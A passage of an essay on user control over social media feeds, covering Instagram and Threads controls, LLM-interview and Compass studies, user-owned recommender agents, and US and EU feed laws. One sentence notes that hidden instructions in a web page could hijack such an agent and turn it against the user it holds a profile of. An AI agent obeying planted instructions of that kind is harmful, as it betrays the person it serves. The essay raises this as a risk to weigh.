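The large platforms have begun to test that doubt. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated) reports that by June 2026 the control covered the main feed, Reels and Explore for English-language users worldwide. Some posts now carry a label, such as "From Running", that shows which interest led to the recommendation and lets users change that interest. The labels partly address the complaint that users can't see the effects of controls.

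The control still deals mostly with topics. It offers no way to request more posts from accounts the user already follows (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later in June, Instagram was testing shortcuts that let people adjust their recommendations while browsing (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*). Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the tests didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

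On Threads, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says the request changes the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply the same request to their own feeds. Three days is about right for following a basketball series or avoiding spoilers, but too short for someone trying to change a habit. A person who wants fewer posts about dieting or drinking also has to say so publicly. People embarrassed by what they want will probably ask for something more respectable or not ask at all. Meta's *User Control* also lists custom feeds on Threads, which show posts about chosen topics or from chosen people.

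X lets users switch between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which removes the predictions but gives users no way to say what they would like instead. YouTube has a "Not interested" button, though Barua and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that negative feedback there has limited impact. Bluesky goes furthest by letting outsiders build feeds and publish them for others to use. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports that people can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Only a small fraction of users on such platforms ever build a feed, according to Barua and colleagues, but people can benefit from feeds that others build. Choosing a stranger's feed takes much less effort than describing one's own, but the result fits the user's preferences less well.

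Neither Instagram nor Meta's announcement about Threads gives figures for how many people use these controls. Most of the evidence that use is low predates them. More people may be willing to type a topic into a box than to search through settings, but only the companies can check whether that is so.

### Interviews and the articulation gap

People who write a description of their ideal feed often leave out things that matter to them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* calls this the articulation gap, in which people want custom feeds but don't foresee the decisions involved in building one. One participant asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer, when they wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another wanted news of "my community" but didn't say where that was.

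The paper connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step. Librarians have long known this problem, so they treat a reader's first request as provisional and ask questions until they find out what the reader needs. The researchers had a language model do the same.

The experiment had 400 participants in the United States, who all began by writing a short description of a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover, and qualities such as tone. After each answer, they said how important it was that the feed follow that preference. The other half wrote a second description with the help of written instructions that covered similar points.

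The system turned each description into a filter, which removed irrelevant posts, and a rating from 0 to 1, which put the rest in order. The researchers kept these steps separate because, when they combined them, a post on a topic that the user had ruled out could still score highly for its other qualities. All the posts came from a database of 20,000 that the researchers had downloaded from Bluesky. Participants rated the top 20 posts from their first description and the top 20 from their second, then compared the two feeds.

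| | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who were interviewed liked 56 percent of the posts in their new feed and disliked 22 percent, compared with 50 percent and 28 percent in their original feed. The written instructions made no significant difference. So telling people what to think about was not enough, and the interview questions seem to have helped because they followed up on what each person had said. Participants also found the interview slightly less frustrating than the written task, although some complained that the model was slow.

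Both feeds in this experiment relied on stated preferences. The baseline was a feed that participants had described themselves, not one that ranked posts by predicted engagement. The result shows that some questions elicit people's preferences better than others, but it doesn't show that people would prefer either feed to the one they already have.

An interview can also extract too much detail. Some participants found the new feed repetitive, and one who had asked for Star Wars got more of it from the feed based on their original description. The interviewer had no information about which posts were in the database, so it could help someone describe in detail a post that wasn't there. The system then had only poor matches to filter and rate, and the extra preferences diluted the one that mattered most. A larger supply of posts would help, as would giving the interviewer information about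 the available posts before it asks for more detail, such as tone.

Interviewed participants also rated their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs. The researchers suggest that answering questions made people think harder about what they wanted and so made them more demanding. The interview may have uncovered preferences they already had, or it may have created some, as the question about law created an ambition in Brown's discontented lawyer. Participants rated the feeds in the same session as the interview, so the study can't show whether these preferences lasted.

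### Prompts while scrolling

An interview captures what someone wants on one occasion. Barua and colleagues argue that people's reflective preferences change, and that people rarely stop scrolling to update their settings. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, Compass, prompts users to update their preferences within the feed.

Suppose a user has asked for more scientific fun facts. When a video about human culture comes up, Compass may ask whether it counts, and broaden or narrow its description of the preference based on her answer. If she watches several video-game clips and then presses "dislike" on one, Compass may suggest a preference for avoiding them. It also occasionally shows her summaries of what she has been watching.

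Compass can't change YouTube's ranking formula, so it influences the feed partly by faking behaviour. When fewer than 6 percent of the videos from the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, the extension searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab. This turns the user's stated preference into clicks and viewing time, which YouTube's recommender was built to learn from. If the recommender responds too slowly, Compass inserts a matching video into the feed directly. It also removes videos that match something the user wants to avoid, so the user never sees them.

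In a test of Compass, 15 people used either the full system or a simpler version for up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days. The simpler version, which seven of them used, also let them write preferences and steered YouTube towards those preferences. But it didn't prompt them while they watched, and they had to open a separate page and press a button to steer the feed again later.

| Average per participant | Compass (8 people) | Simpler version (7 people) |
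|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated behaviour | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The figure of 0.14 means that seven people made one refinement among them. One of them forgot the system existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". By contrast, Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements without leaving the feed. They rated the two versions about equally easy to use, so the prompts don't seem to have disrupted scrolling.

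The study tests whether prompts and continuous adjustment work better than leaving people to manage their own settings. It doesn't compare asking with predicting, because both groups could state their preferences. It also tests the two features only in combination, and Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the automatic simulation. Compass might have achieved much of the improvement by recording a user's first request and continuing to act on it, without asking anything more. To find out, researchers would need a third group with automatic adjustment and no prompts.

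Both versions hid videos that matched the users' "avoid" preferences, with no significant difference between the groups. The simpler version's feeds started much lower and improved faster over the sessions, but still finished behind. The study had few participants, mostly young people recruited from a university, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The difference in refinements is harder to attribute to chance, and it fits what the platforms have said about how rarely people open their settings.

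The simulation also deals with a problem that affects every control on a feed that still learns from behaviour. Someone might ask once for less football and then watch the next 50 football clips to the end. Unless the request carries a lot of weight or never expires, those 50 signals will outweigh it and football will return. This may frustrate the user, or she may have changed her mind and want football again. Compass favours the written preference, but its prompts give her regular chances to revise it.

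### Agents that choose for the user

All these methods leave the platform's recommender in place. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing it with an agent that belongs to the user. The agent would talk with her about what she wants, then search social networks, blogs and other sites for her. For example, it could gather news of her friends from four networks into one feed.

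Such an agent would need a written account of the user's preferences and values that she could inspect and correct, and a record of what it had already shown her. It would find candidate items, compare them with both documents, and rank them by reasoning about which would serve her best. Some of her preferences might be near-absolute constraints and others much weaker. Since the agent would understand posts by reading them, it wouldn't need to know how millions of other people had behaved. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and stresses that they could learn about people's values by discussing those values with them directly.

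Such an agent would avoid several failures of existing controls. The user could ask why it had recommended something and get an answer in words, and a correction could take effect immediately instead of after weeks of scrolling. Advertising interests would also not influence the agent's recommendations if the company supplying it had no stake in advertising. Lazar and colleagues worry that large technology companies could use agents to control people's lives in finer detail.

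Lazar and colleagues discuss many other objections. Platforms may refuse to let outside agents browse their sites, and Lazar expects them to. Someone could also hide instructions in a web page that hijack the agent and turn it against the user while it holds a detailed description of her. Lazar and colleagues consider this a serious threat but not clearly worse than the present situation. Agents could also turn social media into a "ghost town", where software reads the posts and people no longer see one another's reactions. They consider none of these problems insurmountable.

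They admit that "there is no easy solution" to the amount of work that agents would require from users, and say that designers must balance asking questions against keeping the system effortless to use. The interview study and Compass give some reason for hope, because people tolerated questions that were specific and well timed. But participants in both were paid, and nobody has shown that ordinary users will keep answering for months.

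The proposal offers an argument, not an experiment. Developers are building recommenders that run on the user's side, as in *AgentRecommender* (2026). But to support the larger claims, researchers would have to give people a personal agent for long enough to see whether they keep using it and are glad of its choices.

### From topics to higher-order preferences

People could express a higher-order preference through several of these methods, but they seldom do. The item surveys that Cunningham and colleagues list ask whether a post was worth the user's time, informative, funny or misleading. Buttons record reactions to a post or an account, and Instagram's control collects topics. Even Compass, which was designed to encourage reflection, mostly collected requests such as "Beatles History" and "New York Restaurants". Barua and colleagues report that participants rarely expressed preferences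 about variety, pacing or compulsive use, and suspect that prompts in a feed direct attention to whatever is on the screen.

Some of these requests may still be reflective preferences. The interview's opening questions, about what the feed is for and how the user wants to feel, may encourage more thought than a topic box does. But even a carefully considered request for history videos is a lower-order preference.

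Collecting higher-order preferences would be technically easy, since a survey or an interviewer could ask about them. Turning the answers into a ranking is harder. Suppose a user tells a system like CTRL-Rec, "I wish quarrels bored me." The system has to score every clip by how well it satisfies that request, so it will probably just give quarrels lower scores. That treats her wish as a request for fewer quarrels, which may help her avoid them without making them any less tempting.

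Other higher-order wishes need a plan. The listener who wants to learn to love jazz needs easy recordings first and harder ones later, so the right item depends on what she has already heard and how she responded. CTRL-Rec scores each item separately, and its designers say it can't yet handle a request for an even mix of two kinds of item, let alone a six-month course of training. An agent with a record of past recommendations could in principle follow such a plan. Lazar and colleagues say that language models can accommodate higher-order preferences, but they don't explain how one would affect the ranking.

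An agent would also have to deal with people who contradict themselves. A user might tell it in the morning to keep her away from quarrels, then tell it at eleven at night to show her some. Both are clearly stated preferences. Lazar and colleagues want users to be able to edit their preferences and override the agent's suggestions, which is a sensible protection against an agent that has misunderstood them. But if the agent obeys the latest instruction, her morning request will fail at night, when she needs it. A screen-time limit helps partly because it is inconvenient to remove. She could similarly ask the agent to make her morning request harder to override, for example by waiting ten minutes before it obeys a late-night request for quarrels, but she would have to choose this in the morning.

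## What laws and bills require of feeds

In the United States, platforms that let people say what they want to see mostly do so by choice. New York and California have passed laws on personalised feeds, but only to protect children. A research institute has drafted a model bill that would make users' stated preferences the default aim of ranking for everyone. The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Each of these texts draws a slightly different line between what a user asked for and what a system inferred.

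### New York and California

New York enacted its Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024. The state published the final rules on 29 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) that under-18s will by default see posts only from accounts they follow or have selected, in a set sequence such as newest first. A parent can consent to a personalised feed, but the platform cannot shut out a child whose parent refuses. Adults will have to show that they are at least 18 to get a personalised feed.

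The statute in the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* applies the term "addictive feed" to any feed that selects or orders users' posts "based, in whole or in part, on information associated with the user". Nobody has to show that the feed is addictive. Typed requests and clicks are both information associated with the user, so a feed that relies on either one falls within the definition unless an exception applies.

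The main exception is for posts that the user has "expressly and unambiguously requested". The user can request specific media, or posts from an author, page or group they subscribe to, and can ask the platform to block those posts or move them up or down. This exception doesn't apply if other information about the user also affects the order. A feed of followed accounts is exempt if it shows the newest posts first, but not if the platform sorts it by predicted clicks. Other exceptions cover search results, private messages, and privacy and accessibility settings.

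California's SB 976, also from 2024, has a similar structure. Its definition of an addictive feed, in Public.law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, includes feeds based on "information provided by the user". The exception for media that users expressly request doesn't require a subscription, but it doesn't apply to video or audio that plays automatically. Searches are exempt only if the search terms are not persistently associated with the user or device.

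The wording of the two statutes suggests the following results for a 14-year-old who likes baking and has no parental consent.

| What she does | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a baker and sees the baker's posts in order | Allowed | Allowed, without autoplay |
| Asks to see the baker's posts first | Allowed | Allowed, without autoplay |
| Searches for "sourdough" | Allowed | Allowed if the app does not keep the search terms |
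| Types "more baking" into a setting that the app remembers | Apparently restricted | Apparently restricted |
| Gives a video five stars, and the app predicts her rating of others | Restricted | Restricted |
| Watches baking clips to the end, and the app shows her more | Restricted | Restricted |

The fourth row matters most for systems that ask people what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" control collects topics, as do most of the language-model systems that researchers have tested. But the exceptions cover named items and sources, so a lasting request for a topic appears to need the same parental consent as a feed trained on viewing time. New York exempts selection based on information that is neither persistently associated with the user nor about their past interactions. An app that asked users each evening what they were in the mood for, and then deleted the answer, might qualify.

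The final rules also limit what a platform may infer from a request. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, the previous interactions that make a feed count as addictive include the pages and groups a user subscribes to. An app may show a girl posts from a baking page she follows, but it apparently can't use the fact that she follows it to recommend another page.

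The rules apply only to platforms whose monthly active users spend at least 20 percent of their time on addictive feeds, measured over any six-month period. A messaging app with a video feed, for example, would be covered if users spent at least 12 minutes of every hour in the app on that feed.

Both states distinguish requests from inferences, but only when the request names an item or a source. The distinction no longer applies once a parent consents or the user proves to be an adult, and the platform may then rank by clicks, survey answers or anything else.

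NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York's attorney general on 23 November 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the Act. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want to keep their personalised feeds.

California's SB 976 at first restricts feeds only for users the company actually knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, a company must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before providing an addictive feed without parental consent, according to Public.law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. The state attorney general must adopt rules on age checks and parental consent by the same date. The state published proposed rules on 15 May 2026 and then began reviewing public comments, according to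 the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026).

California has since passed a stricter law for younger children. AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bans addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplaying videos for under-16s from 1 January 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against it (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*). TikTok objected that the law restricts "curating content based on user preferences", which it compared to the work of bookshops and television networks. That phrase doesn't distinguish between preferences inferred from viewing and preferences that users have stated.

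Meta may have to make some of these changes whatever the courts decide. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that the settlement included changes similar to those in AB 1709. In Congress, a bipartisan bill introduced in February 2026 would ban personalised recommendations for under-17s. Policy Soup's *H.R. 7433 (119th) Legislative Design* lists it as still in committee.

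### The Better Feeds model bill

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* is a template for state legislators. It would let platforms keep personalising feeds for adults and children, but any recommender that uses personal data would have to be set by default to maximise one or more measures of "long-term user value".

The meaning of that phrase depends on a chain of definitions:

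- Long-term user value means outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", as users have expressed them through high-value data.
- High-value data means user-provided data, or a platform's predictions from survey data.
- User-provided data means settings, search queries, prompts, survey answers, explicit ratings and other information that users expressly give, as long as it isn't engagement data.
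- Engagement data means records of clicks, comments, shares and viewing time, and also of likes and dislikes.

The first definition describes something close to reflective preferences. The word "aspirations" could also cover some higher-order preferences, such as a listener's wish to learn to love jazz. But the bill accepts a much broader range of evidence than this definition suggests. A midnight search for celebrity gossip is user-provided data, though the user may have given it little thought. A "not interested" button is hard to classify. Someone who presses it is expressly stating a preference, but the bill counts dislikes and "any other form of interaction" with an item as engagement. The bill would let a regulator write more specific definitions.

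Because the bill includes predictions, it can work on a large platform, where most people never answer a survey about most videos. This also means the bill regulates what a recommender is optimized for more than the data it learns from. A platform could still use clicks and viewing time to predict how someone would answer a survey, as Meta does for Facebook Reels.

Meta's formula would probably still not comply as a default, because it maximises a sum in which the predicted survey answer is added to many predictions of engagement. In the invented example of the car-park quarrel and the bicycle tutorial, the quarrel still ranked first when the survey term had a weight of 2. A feed that maximised the chance of a "worth my time" answer would put the tutorial first, by 0.8 to 0.2, however long people would have looked at the quarrel.

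A company would still have much freedom to choose its measures. The bill defines them as the ones the platform itself uses, and it sets no standard for a good survey question. A company with a video app could ask users "Did you enjoy this clip?" and never ask whether they were glad to have spent the evening on clips. It would have to publish its measures every year, so critics could at least see which question it had picked.

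The bill would also require platforms to let people say, with very few taps, which types of items they want recommended or blocked, and to take "all reasonable steps" to act on the answers. This covers requests about topics, which New York and California leave out. The bill would not apply to a platform whose feed used no personal data except settings the user selected. This exemption is perhaps the clearest distinction in any of the American texts between asking people what they want and inferring it.

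#### Testing a feed for a year

The bill would require platforms to test changes with holdout groups, meaning users who keep the old design while everyone else gets the new one. Each test would have to last at least 12 months. Every year the platform would publish its measures of long-term user value for both groups, and an independent auditor would check the process.

Suppose a platform keeps 100,000 people on January's ranking and changes the feed 40 times during the year for everyone else. In December, 64 percent of the holdout group and 60 percent of the other users say the feed was worth their time. The public would learn that the year's changes, taken together, had made the feed worse by users' own account. But the bill requires only one holdout group, so the public wouldn't learn which changes were responsible unless the platform had set up separate groups to test them.

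A year is much longer than many companies' tests, which can end before a change shows its full effect. The harm from Facebook's removal of quality terms was clear after two years, but even a 12-month test might have been too short to find it.

The bill's disclosure rules are less precise. Platforms would have to list each recommender and its inputs, and sort its weights into four groups by importance. X, whose 2025 code listed 30 weights, would have to identify the seven or eight that mattered most. Readers could learn that replies counted heavily, but not how many likes a reply was worth. Companies would also have to disclose each year the targets they set for their product teams. This might be more informative, because it would show whether managers reward engineers for satisfied users or for longer sessions.

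The Knight-Georgetown Institute also publishes a looser version, *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*. It requires platforms to offer adults a feed optimised on high-value data, but to make such a feed the default only for minors. If a platform doesn't have enough information to optimise a minor's feed this way, it must show a non-personalised feed instead.

This version defines high-value data to include predictions of any user-provided data, whereas the model bill includes only predictions from surveys. Search queries are user-provided data, so a system that predicted a user's next search might count as using high-value data. The narrower definition seems better for the bill's purpose, because the broader one would let a forecast of impulsive behaviour qualify.

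### The bills in Illinois and Alabama

State Senator Sue Rezin introduced nearly the whole model bill in Illinois on 5 February 2026 as the *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It keeps the long-term user value default and the year-long holdouts. It omits the model's schedule of damages, which starts at $5,000 per user per violation, and relies instead on the state's existing consumer fraud law.

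The Alabama bill HB 171, which Representative Ben Robbins introduced in January 2026, took only some of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's ideas. Section 3 of the Alabama Legislature's *HB171* (2026) would have required platforms to let users "expressly and unambiguously communicate their preferences" about types of items, and to take all reasonable steps to follow those preferences. In its press release *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026), the institute welcomed this as a remedy for the common experience of pressing "hide" or "show more" and seeing no change.

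Robbins combined this duty with a restriction on addictive feeds modelled on New York's, and the two parts don't fit together well. Section 3 applied to types of items, while the exceptions to the restriction covered only specific media, authors, pages and groups. If a girl whose parents hadn't consented asked for more baking posts, Section 3 would have required the platform to follow her request, but doing so would apparently have made her feed an addictive one, which the platform couldn't legally show her. The exceptions also let users ask for posts to be blocked or moved down but, unlike New York's, didn't mention requests to move them up.

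The conflict never reached a court. HB 171 stayed in the House Children and Senior Advocacy committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) lists it as dead. The bill did not make stated preferences the default or require holdout tests, so even if it had passed, an adult who never opened the preference controls could have kept a feed ranked entirely by predicted engagement.

### Europe's option without profiling

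The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders for adults as well as children. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms don't have to offer more than one way of ordering content, but those that do must let users switch at any time, from the part of the interface where the content is ordered.

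Under Article 38, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also give each of their recommenders at least one option that isn't based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or personal preferences.

A feed can avoid profiling and still ignore users' stated preferences. A video platform could comply with Article 38 by listing the most popular clips in the country, regardless of what the user has asked for. A chronological feed does use people's decisions to follow accounts, but it treats all such decisions alike. Suppose a woman follows her sister, who posts once a day, and a news outlet that posts 40 times. If she reads the newest 20 posts each evening, she will miss her sister's post about half the time, even though she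 never asked to see 40 times as much from the outlet.

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter supports this. Showing tweets in chronological order, instead of ranking them by inferred preferences, did not bring the feed closer overall to what people said they wanted, although it did for political tweets.

Many systems that rank by stated preferences also involve profiling. A model that predicts how someone would answer a survey uses personal data to predict that person's preferences, so a platform couldn't use it in the Article 38 option. The Act therefore guarantees that users can opt out of inference, but it doesn't require platforms to act on the preferences users state.

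Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do so, which recommend that recommenders prioritize explicit signals from minors, such as deliberately chosen topics and survey answers, over signals inferred from engagement. In New York, by contrast, a platform apparently needs a parent's consent to base a 14-year-old's feed on a topic choice it has stored. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28.

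In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option of a feed without profiling easy to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to preserve a user's choice of feed. Both apps already offered feeds without profiling, but they returned to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, had sued Meta. The judgment protects a stated preference about which feed to use, but not about what the feed contains. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million, and Meta said it would appeal.

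The Commission has concentrated on the risks of design. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had breached the Act by not properly assessing and reducing the risk of compulsive use from its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. The case rests on the platform's duty to manage risks, so it doesn't depend on whether users asked for what they saw.

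The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that would deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public between July and October 2025, and in its work programme it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to a proposal before it can bind any platform.

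### What American speech law leaves open

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, so how far it can regulate feeds depends largely on whether a company is speaking when it orders one. The Supreme Court partly answered that question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform as expressing itself when it compiles a feed using its own content standards, for example by removing or demoting hateful posts.

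The Court left open whether the First Amendment protects a purely predictive feed, one whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want without any independent content standards.

Few real feeds may fit that description. The simplified value model deducts points for clickbait and low-quality news, and those deductions reflect the company's own standards. If one such penalty makes the whole ordering expressive, the category the Court set aside may be almost empty. If courts instead consider each part of a formula separately, a state might have more freedom to regulate the use of predicted clicks than the penalties.

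Another gap concerns feeds that follow users' requests. A system that carries out the instruction "more baking" doesn't seem to express the company's opinion about baking, so the doubt about predictive feeds may extend to it. But a law that required companies to rank by users' answers could force a company to drop an order it had chosen for its own reasons. The Knight-Georgetown Institute seems to have anticipated this problem. Its modular text covers only how platforms optimise their recommenders, and it treats content moderation as a separate process that platforms can continue under their own rules.

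In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block SB 976's restriction on addictive feeds. According to the summary of the ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, some personalised feeds may be expressive, but this is a "fact intensive" question. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of one application of it, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, and it failed to do so.

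The Ninth Circuit noted that *Moody* had "left open the outer limits of which algorithm-based feeds are expressive", as quoted in EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, had filed a brief urging the court to rule as it did.

NetChoice also couldn't challenge the feed provision on its members' behalf. As Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta* explains, whether a feed is expressive depends on the particular platform and its algorithm, so the individual companies would have to take part. NetChoice did win one challenge, to a provision that restricted the display of like counts. The court considered it too early to rule on the age checks.

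The ruling therefore left the main question unanswered, and it gave companies a reason to sue individually and produce evidence about their own algorithms. The separate lawsuits by Google, Meta and TikTok against AB 1709 could supply that evidence. NetChoice's New York case is in a different federal circuit, so the court there doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

Another appeals court has given some weight to whether a user asked for what she saw. *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the Third Circuit decided in August 2024, concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her. TikTok invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The court cited *Moody* and held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 didn't bar the claim. It stressed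 that the recommendation didn't depend on any specific input from her, and suggested that the analysis might differ if she had found the video by searching.

If other courts adopted this reasoning, platforms would have more legal protection for carrying out users' requests than for making unrequested recommendations. But under the same reasoning, an inferred recommendation is the company's own expression, which could strengthen a First Amendment challenge to laws like New York's. Courts also disagree about Section 230. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that it did protect Facebook's algorithmic arrangement of other people's posts. Google, Meta and TikTok rely on both Section 230 and the First Amendment in their lawsuits over AB 1709.

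### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Bans | Requires | Makes the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Takes effect 25 January 2027; NetChoice is suing | Addictive feeds and overnight notifications for under-18s without parental consent | Age checks for addictive feeds | For minors, posts from chosen accounts in a set order |
| California, SB 976 | Feed provision survived appeal in 2025; age-check duty starts 1 January 2027 | Addictive feeds for under-18s without parental consent | Reasonable determination of age | For minors, a feed outside the definition |
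| California, AB 1709 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; Google, Meta and TikTok are suing | Addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay for under-16s | Reasonable measures to verify age | For under-16s, a service without those features |
| Better Feeds model bill | Template; introduced in Illinois as SB 3454 | Worse service or higher prices for people who use their rights | Controls that platforms act on, disclosure, 12-month holdouts | Ranking for long-term user value |
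| Alabama, HB 171 | Dead | Addictive feeds without age checks or parental consent; overnight notifications to minors | Controls that platforms act on, disclosure of weights | Nothing for adults |
| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Nothing about ranking | Explanation of main parameters; easy switching where options exist | Nothing |
| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force for very large platforms | Nothing about ranking | At least one option without profiling | Nothing; the profiled feed can remain the default |
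| EU, Digital Fairness Act | Planned; no binding law | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

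## Should regulation favour stated preferences?

No current law makes an adult's stated wishes the main aim of their feed. Supporters of such a law have to show that platforms won't pursue those wishes on their own, and that legislators can require this without deciding what adults ought to watch.

### Time that users regret

A company funded by advertising can earn as much from time its users regret as from time they enjoy. Iorio (2026), in *To protect kids online, don’t ban them from social media. Regulate design*, argues that companies know their designs endanger children but keep using them because the profit incentive is too strong. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, says more cautiously that business models drive the design of feeds, and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable.

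Giving users what they want is often profitable, though. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray says there is a good argument that people who keep returning to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. Meta's test on Facebook Reels, which no law required, raised both survey ratings and engagement. The case for regulation therefore rests on the requests that cost a platform money. If a woman gets the bicycle tutorials she asked for, closes the app ten minutes earlier and visits no more often than before, the company loses ten minutes of advertising.

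She also can't bargain over this, just as the customers in David George's *Preference Pollution* can't, and she doesn't know how much weight her requests carry now. In *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, Huq describes a moral argument against platforms based on this inequality. According to that argument, the relationship allows manipulation, exploitation or even a kind of domination, and is objectionable even if it never changes how users behave. A legal right to instruct the feed would shift a little power from platforms to users.

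In most markets, customers who can't bargain can at least leave. Social media is harder to leave, and one group of economists has measured how hard it is.

### Products people use but wish did not exist

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, whose answers had real money riding on them. They first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. They then asked the same question, assuming that the other participating students at their university had also been asked to quit. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students, including themselves, to quit together.

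| Who gives up the app for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| The student, when others have been asked to quit too | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| All participating students, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to quit. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people wish a product didn't exist but use it because being the only one without it would be worse.

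If a student values a world without TikTok at $0, using TikTok at −$24, and being the only one without it at −$79, she would need to be paid −24 − (−79) = $55 to quit alone. An economist who looked only at that $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits her, although she would pay $24 to live in a world without it. This can happen without any lapse of self-control, because using the app is her best option once everyone else has it.

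Among users who said they would rather live in a world without the app, 76 percent of Instagram users and 40 percent of TikTok users mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. Fewer mentioned addiction (11 percent for Instagram and 33 percent for TikTok). In a comparison experiment on map apps, 5 percent of students preferred a world without them, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

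These figures come from a self-selected group. Only 57 percent of the students who started the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. A four-week break is also a smaller change than abolishing the app. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60 percent who would pay for a campus-wide break.

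The study didn't test feed controls, but it suggests a limit to what they can do. A student who types "less campus gossip" into a settings box changes only her own feed. Her classmates still see the gossip and talk about it at lunch, so the control may increase her fear of missing out. She wants everyone to see less of the gossip. This is a lower-order preference about other people's feeds as well as her own, so no individual setting can satisfy it.

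Coordination might help. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) describes the trap as one people could escape by leaving together. Bursztyn and colleagues are less hopeful. Even when others had been asked to quit, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to join them (second row of the table), so each member of any agreement to leave would have a reason to break it.

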